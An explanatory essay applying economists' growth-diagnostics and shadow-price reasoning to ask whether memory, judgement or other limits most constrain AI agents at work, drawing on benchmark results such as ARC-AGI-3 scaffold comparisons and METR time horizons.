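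The result depends on people continuing to find useful techniques. They may never find the method that takes 15 minutes, and if each claim always needs at least 30 minutes of a person's attention, 100 hours of staff time will never handle more than 200 claims. Jones's argument is also about capital and labour in general, so it can't show whether firms will find ways to do without a particular ability such as memory. It does suggest that estimates from a technology's first years will overstate how much its weaknesses limit it later.

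Differences between firms have a similar effect. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, no firm can make up for a missing step by doing more of another. But firms use the same AI in different ways, and when its price falls, those that rely on it heavily can expand while others shrink. The economy as a whole can therefore substitute AI for manual labour more easily than any one firm can.

### What firms can't easily change

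Redesign costs money before it saves any. A warehouse has to buy robots and new shelving even if it ships only a hundred parcels a day, so a small one may be better off having its staff walk to the shelves. AI could make some redesigns cheaper, since it can rewrite old software or turn a firm's paper records into text. It is less help with altering a building or retraining staff.

Legal responsibility may also keep a person in the middle of a process. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in one case out of a thousand, and each mistake costs the firm $50,000 in compensation. The expected cost is $50 a case, so it would be worth paying someone $20 a case to check the work if they caught at least 40% of the mistakes. An insurer or a regulator might require the check even if the checker caught fewer. In the six-step job with the weak steps at the end, a compulsory 12-minute check halfway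 through the AI chain would raise the total from 32 minutes to 44. The firm would lose more than 40% of the time it had saved, even though the AI system's abilities hadn't changed.

Other organisations often decide what form the work must take. A supplier can't change the invoice format its customer requires, and a taxpayer can't redesign the tax return. AT&T had unusual freedom to reorganise because it ran most of the telephone system, made the equipment and could expect its customers to learn to dial, but the change to dialling still took decades.

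Cochrane's choice of AI tools is a small example of this. Cochrane invited proposals and received 48, according to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It scored them on data protection, copyright, how well they had been validated and whether they could work with RevMan, the software its reviewers use. On a ten-point scale for agreement with RAISE, a set of principles for using AI responsibly in such reviews, otto-SR scored seven and a rival called Laser AI scored six. But Cochrane ranked Laser AI, and not otto-SR, among the top two of the nine shortlisted tools.

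## How to tell which constraint binds

The system that wrote medical reviews needed an email account, AT&T needed new telephones in its customers' homes, and Patel wants an editor that learns. A firm with a limited budget has to decide which of its own limits to address first. The inference from GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage assumes that nothing else limits the system before memory does. A capability profile can't confirm this because it shows how large each weakness is, but not how much it reduces the system's usefulness.

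### What a little more would be worth

Economists call the gain from loosening a limit slightly its shadow price, whether or not anyone charges that price. *Why do we need diagnostics?*, by the development consultancy OPM, defines it as the change in the objective when the limited input changes.

If a clerk approves 200 stock entries in an eight-hour day while the AI system prepares 1,000, one more hour of the clerk's time produces 25 more approved entries. If each is worth $2 to the firm, the shadow price of that hour is $50, and overtime is worth buying for anything less. Better vision produces no more approved entries, so its shadow price is zero however badly the system reads. Once the firm has enough clerks to approve every good entry, another hour of checking is worth nothing, and better vision becomes valuable because it produces more good entries.

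A constraint binds when its shadow price is above zero. Several can bind at once, so the firm should compare each improvement's value with its cost. It should also consider large improvements, since a small one may achieve nothing, as in the six-step job with scattered weak steps.

### Low schooling and slow growth

Development economists have faced the same problem with countries. Poor countries often have little schooling, but a lack of schooling may not be what keeps them poor. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, reports that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010. On average, the effort to improve schooling did not raise income per person. Part of the reason is that many pupils learned little. But some poor countries also have many educated young people without jobs, which suggests that a shortage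 of education isn't what holds those countries back.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed a way to find out what does. They start from an economy with many distortions, such as bad taxes or unreliable courts. If *u* is the welfare of the average person and τⱼ is the size of distortion *j*, the effect of a small change in that distortion is

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + indirect effects through the other distortions

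Here λⱼ is the shadow price, the direct gain from slightly reducing the distortion τⱼ. The largest τ need not have the largest λ. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but if its firms see nothing worth investing in, abolishing the tax will hardly affect growth. A capability profile resembles a list of τs, since it shows how far each ability is from a human standard. We would need to know the λs to conclude that memory is the binding constraint.

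The indirect effects can turn an improvement into a loss. Suppose a tariff on imports has already made an industry too large. Cutting the tariff on the parts that industry uses makes it more profitable, so it grows further. Similarly, a better memory might have made the AI agents that reviewed Bun's new code less critical. Hausmann and colleagues think such effects are usually too hard to predict, so they recommend starting with the constraint that has the largest direct effect.

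Workers in Brazil and El Salvador had some of the lowest levels of schooling in Latin America. The financial return to education was about the highest in the region in Brazil but below average in El Salvador. If a lack of schooling had been holding El Salvador back, employers there should have been competing for the few educated workers and paying them well. More schooling might therefore have helped Brazil grow, but it was unlikely to do much for El Salvador at the time.

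### Four signs of a binding constraint

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the approach into practical advice, and Santos and Hani apply four of its signs of a binding constraint to education. If a shortage of skills is holding a country back, skilled workers should be expensive, growth should respond when their number changes, firms should make an effort to work around the shortage, and the firms that need skills least should do best. The same signs can help show whether memory is holding back AI agents.

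If memory has a high price, customers would pay much more for an agent that remembers than for an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Market prices seldom show this, because memory is usually sold as part of a larger product. But a firm can ask itself how much it would pay each month for perfect memory, and how much it would pay to halve the number of mistakes. Patel might pay a lot for memory, while the company that processes delivery notes would pay nothing, even if both used the same AI system, which scores zero on memory.

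A change in the supply of something can also help show whether a lack of it was the constraint. Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, which gave the country more to invest. Domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment barely changed, so a lack of savings was probably not the problem. For an AI agent, the equivalent test is to improve its memory and change nothing else. We can also look at what happens when other things improve and memory doesn't. The rise in Patel's ratings of AI systems' work suggests that something other than memory caused part of the earlier shortfall.

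Programmers put effort into working around agents' missing memory, using porting guides, saved lists of errors and platforms such as Prove2Me. They also put effort into dealing with unreliable work, for instance by having agents review each other's code, so a firm has to compare how much time each problem takes. If an employee spends two hours a week writing notes for an agent and ten hours checking its work, perfect memory would save at most two hours and perfect reliability at most ten. Neither figure includes work that the firm has given up trying to automate.

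*Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, by Hahn, quotes Hausmann's illustration of the last sign. The Sahara has many camels and very few hippopotamuses. Hippopotamuses need much more water, which suggests that water limits which animals can live there. AI agents have done especially well in programming and mathematics, where a newcomer can find most of what they need in writing. We would expect this if memory were the binding constraint. But a computer can also check much of the work in these fields, so we would expect the same pattern if the constraint were poor judgement. Agents' performance in other kinds of work could help separate the two explanations.

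| | A computer can measure success | Success is a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Full written record** | Porting a program | Drafting a legal argument from a complete case file |
| **Most of the history unwritten** | Improving a shop's online sales when nobody documented earlier campaigns | Editing a podcast |

If memory is the main limit, agents should do well at both jobs in the top row. If judgement is the main limit, they should do well at both jobs in the left-hand column.

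Rodrik used the camels to question whether it is useful to ask successful firms what holds them back, since those firms may need the scarce thing least. Hahn replied that a camel would still worry about water. He also suggested separating the constraints on existing firms from those that prevent new firms from appearing. A survey of companies that use AI agents would miss the second kind. Software companies might ask for agents that make fewer mistakes, while a company that relies on years of unrecorded dealings with its clients might have given up on an agent after a week and never received the survey.

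### A hundred failed jobs

A firm can estimate shadow prices from its own failures. In an invented example, an AI system fails at 100 jobs, and someone works out what each would have needed to succeed. Ten failed because of memory alone, 50 because of poor quality alone and 25 because of both. The other 15 failed for other reasons, such as a missing password.

| Improvement | Jobs rescued |
|---|---|
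| Memory fixed | 10 |
| Quality fixed | 50 |
| Both fixed | 85 |

The results would be the same whether the system had scored zero for memory and 60% for quality or the reverse.

Memory played a part in 35 of the failures, but better memory alone would rescue only 10 of those jobs, because the other 25 would still fail because of poor quality. A manager who counted every job in which the system forgot something would expect to rescue all 35. If the firm fixes quality first, better memory will rescue 35 of the 50 jobs that still fail. Hausmann and colleagues describe a similar change in the Dominican Republic, which grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms. Its weak institutions did more harm as it grew, and it eventually had a banking crisis.

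Cost also matters. If a $1,000 memory tool rescues 10 jobs and a $10,000 model that fixes quality rescues 50, the tool costs $100 per rescued job and the model costs $200. If the firm can afford only one more improvement at the tool's price, it should buy the tool, even though quality causes more failures.

The count also leaves out jobs the firm never tried to give the system. Suppose there are 40 of these, all of which depend on knowing a client's history, and the system could do them with better memory alone. Better memory would then add 50 jobs in total, as many as better quality would.

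### When keeping the reasoning tripled the score

A model with a near-zero score can still be widely used, as GPT-4 was despite four zeros in its profile. It can also do other difficult work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple but unfamiliar puzzle games. Yet both models completed most of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the company's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did badly at the games at first, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

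ARC Prize, which runs the test, examined 160 recordings to find out why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed. Judging by the recordings, the problem was poor reasoning. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how that fitted into the game's rules. Opus, for example, finished the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level, where the mistake mattered.

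OpenAI found that the official scaffold for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote only a sixth as much, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

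These changes might have helped GPT-5.5 much less, since it was a weaker model. But they show why a firm shouldn't rely only on recordings to diagnose failures. A model that loses its reasoning can look the same in a recording as one that reasons badly. The firm should also rerun a sample of failed jobs with the suspected cause changed and see whether they succeed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison between two scaffolds for a newer model. The standard scaffold let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, and the other preserved its reasoning and compressed long conversations. The headline scores for the two scaffolds come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the table compares the scaffolds at the same level.

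| Reasoning effort | Own notes: score and cost | Reasoning kept: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Keeping the reasoning raised the score by 36 to 60 percentage points and cut the cost, so memory within a game was clearly a binding constraint. Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points when the model had only its notes, but almost nothing when it kept its reasoning, because its score was already close to perfect.

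In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the second kind of scaffold. The winner of a separate competition for open-source systems scored 72.56%. These results concern memory within a game, not memory from month to month.

### Longer tasks without lasting memory

METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates an AI system's time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). At an 80% success rate, it was only 25 minutes. GPT-5 could therefore do some tasks that take people hours, despite scoring zero for memory storage.

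In METR's original data, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that rate held, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would grow to about 31 hours by November 2026. The extrapolated length is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the extrapolated figure anywhere from 13 to 71 hours.

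Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

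Developers achieved this growth with models that didn't learn between sessions, so other limits must have been holding back performance on these tasks. But the human testers were also new to the tasks, so a test like this can't measure the value of six months' experience with the same employer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement is therefore a strong candidate, alongside memory, for the main limit on this kind of work. The two may be connected, since METR's staff probably learned what makes an evaluation useful by running many of them. METR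 could test this by giving a model a full record of its past evaluations, with comments on what went wrong. If the new designs were still useless, missing records would probably not be the reason.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real work, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. It has 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. At its launch, the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. The leading causes of failure were poor quality, incomplete work, and damaged or unusable files. The score is too old to describe current agents, but the causes show that a system can fail at a job well before it needs long-term memory. Because each project is a separate commission, the index is also a poor test of work for a regular client.

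### How exposed a workplace is

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why the same weakness can be trivial for one employer and serious for another. Gans models a benchmark as one mix of tasks and each workplace as another. In this model, an AI system does worse at work than on the benchmark exactly when the workplace relies more than the benchmark does on the tasks the system handles worst.

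Let *e*ᵢ be the system's failure rate on tasks of type *i*, *b*ᵢ that type's share of the benchmark and *w*ᵢ its share of the firm's work. The firm's overall failure rate exceeds the benchmark's by the sum of (*w*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × *e*ᵢ over all types. Suppose a system fails at 5% of self-contained tasks and 60% of tasks that depend on past dealings with a client. The table shows what would happen if better memory halved the second rate.

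| | Tasks that depend on past dealings | Failures now | Failures with better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Software firm | 2% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Advertising agency | 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% |

Better memory would prevent 25 times as many failures per task at the agency as at the software firm. The benchmark would overstate the value of better memory to the software firm and understate it to the agency. Gans therefore recommends that AI companies report scores for each category of task, so that customers can weight them to match their own work. An organisation can also audit its mix of tasks before it commits to a system, to decide which weaknesses to fix and which results to check.

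The audit should cover all the work the firm needs done, including tasks that employees don't give to AI because it does them badly. It should also measure how much harm each kind of failure does, as well as how often it happens, because missing a patient's allergy once could do more harm than misspelling a thousand names.

### Experiments that would settle the question for memory

Comparing agents that keep their notes with agents that lose them would show whether the notes help. To find out whether memory is the main constraint, researchers would also have to vary something else. They could give the same sequence of jobs to an older and a newer model, each with and without its notes, and compare the gain from the notes with the gain from the newer model. If both gains were large, they could compare the cost of each. If the notes helped the newer model much more, that would be evidence that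 memory becomes more important as models improve.

Researchers could also vary the amount of memory by having different groups of agents keep records of the last one, five, 20 or 100 jobs. If performance stopped improving after five, the length of the record would not be the binding constraint beyond that point. A different kind of memory might still help, since written records may not convey a skill.

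Researchers could estimate the most an agent could gain from remembering facts by pairing it with an employee who knows the history of the work. The employee would supply every relevant fact, including ones the agent didn't know to ask about, but give no other help. If the agent still did much worse than a person with six months' experience, forgotten facts couldn't be the whole explanation. Researchers could then train one copy of the model on the firm's past work and another on the same amount of work from a similar firm. If the first copy did better, it would have learned something from that particular firm's work that the facts alone did not provide.

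The experiments would have to cover several occupations. A tax adviser may see a client once a year and find most of the necessary history in last year's return. A social worker may visit the same family every week and notice changes too slight to write down. Better memory would probably help an AI system more with the social worker's job, but the system would also need good judgement, and a lack of trust from the family could limit its use even if it remembered every visit.
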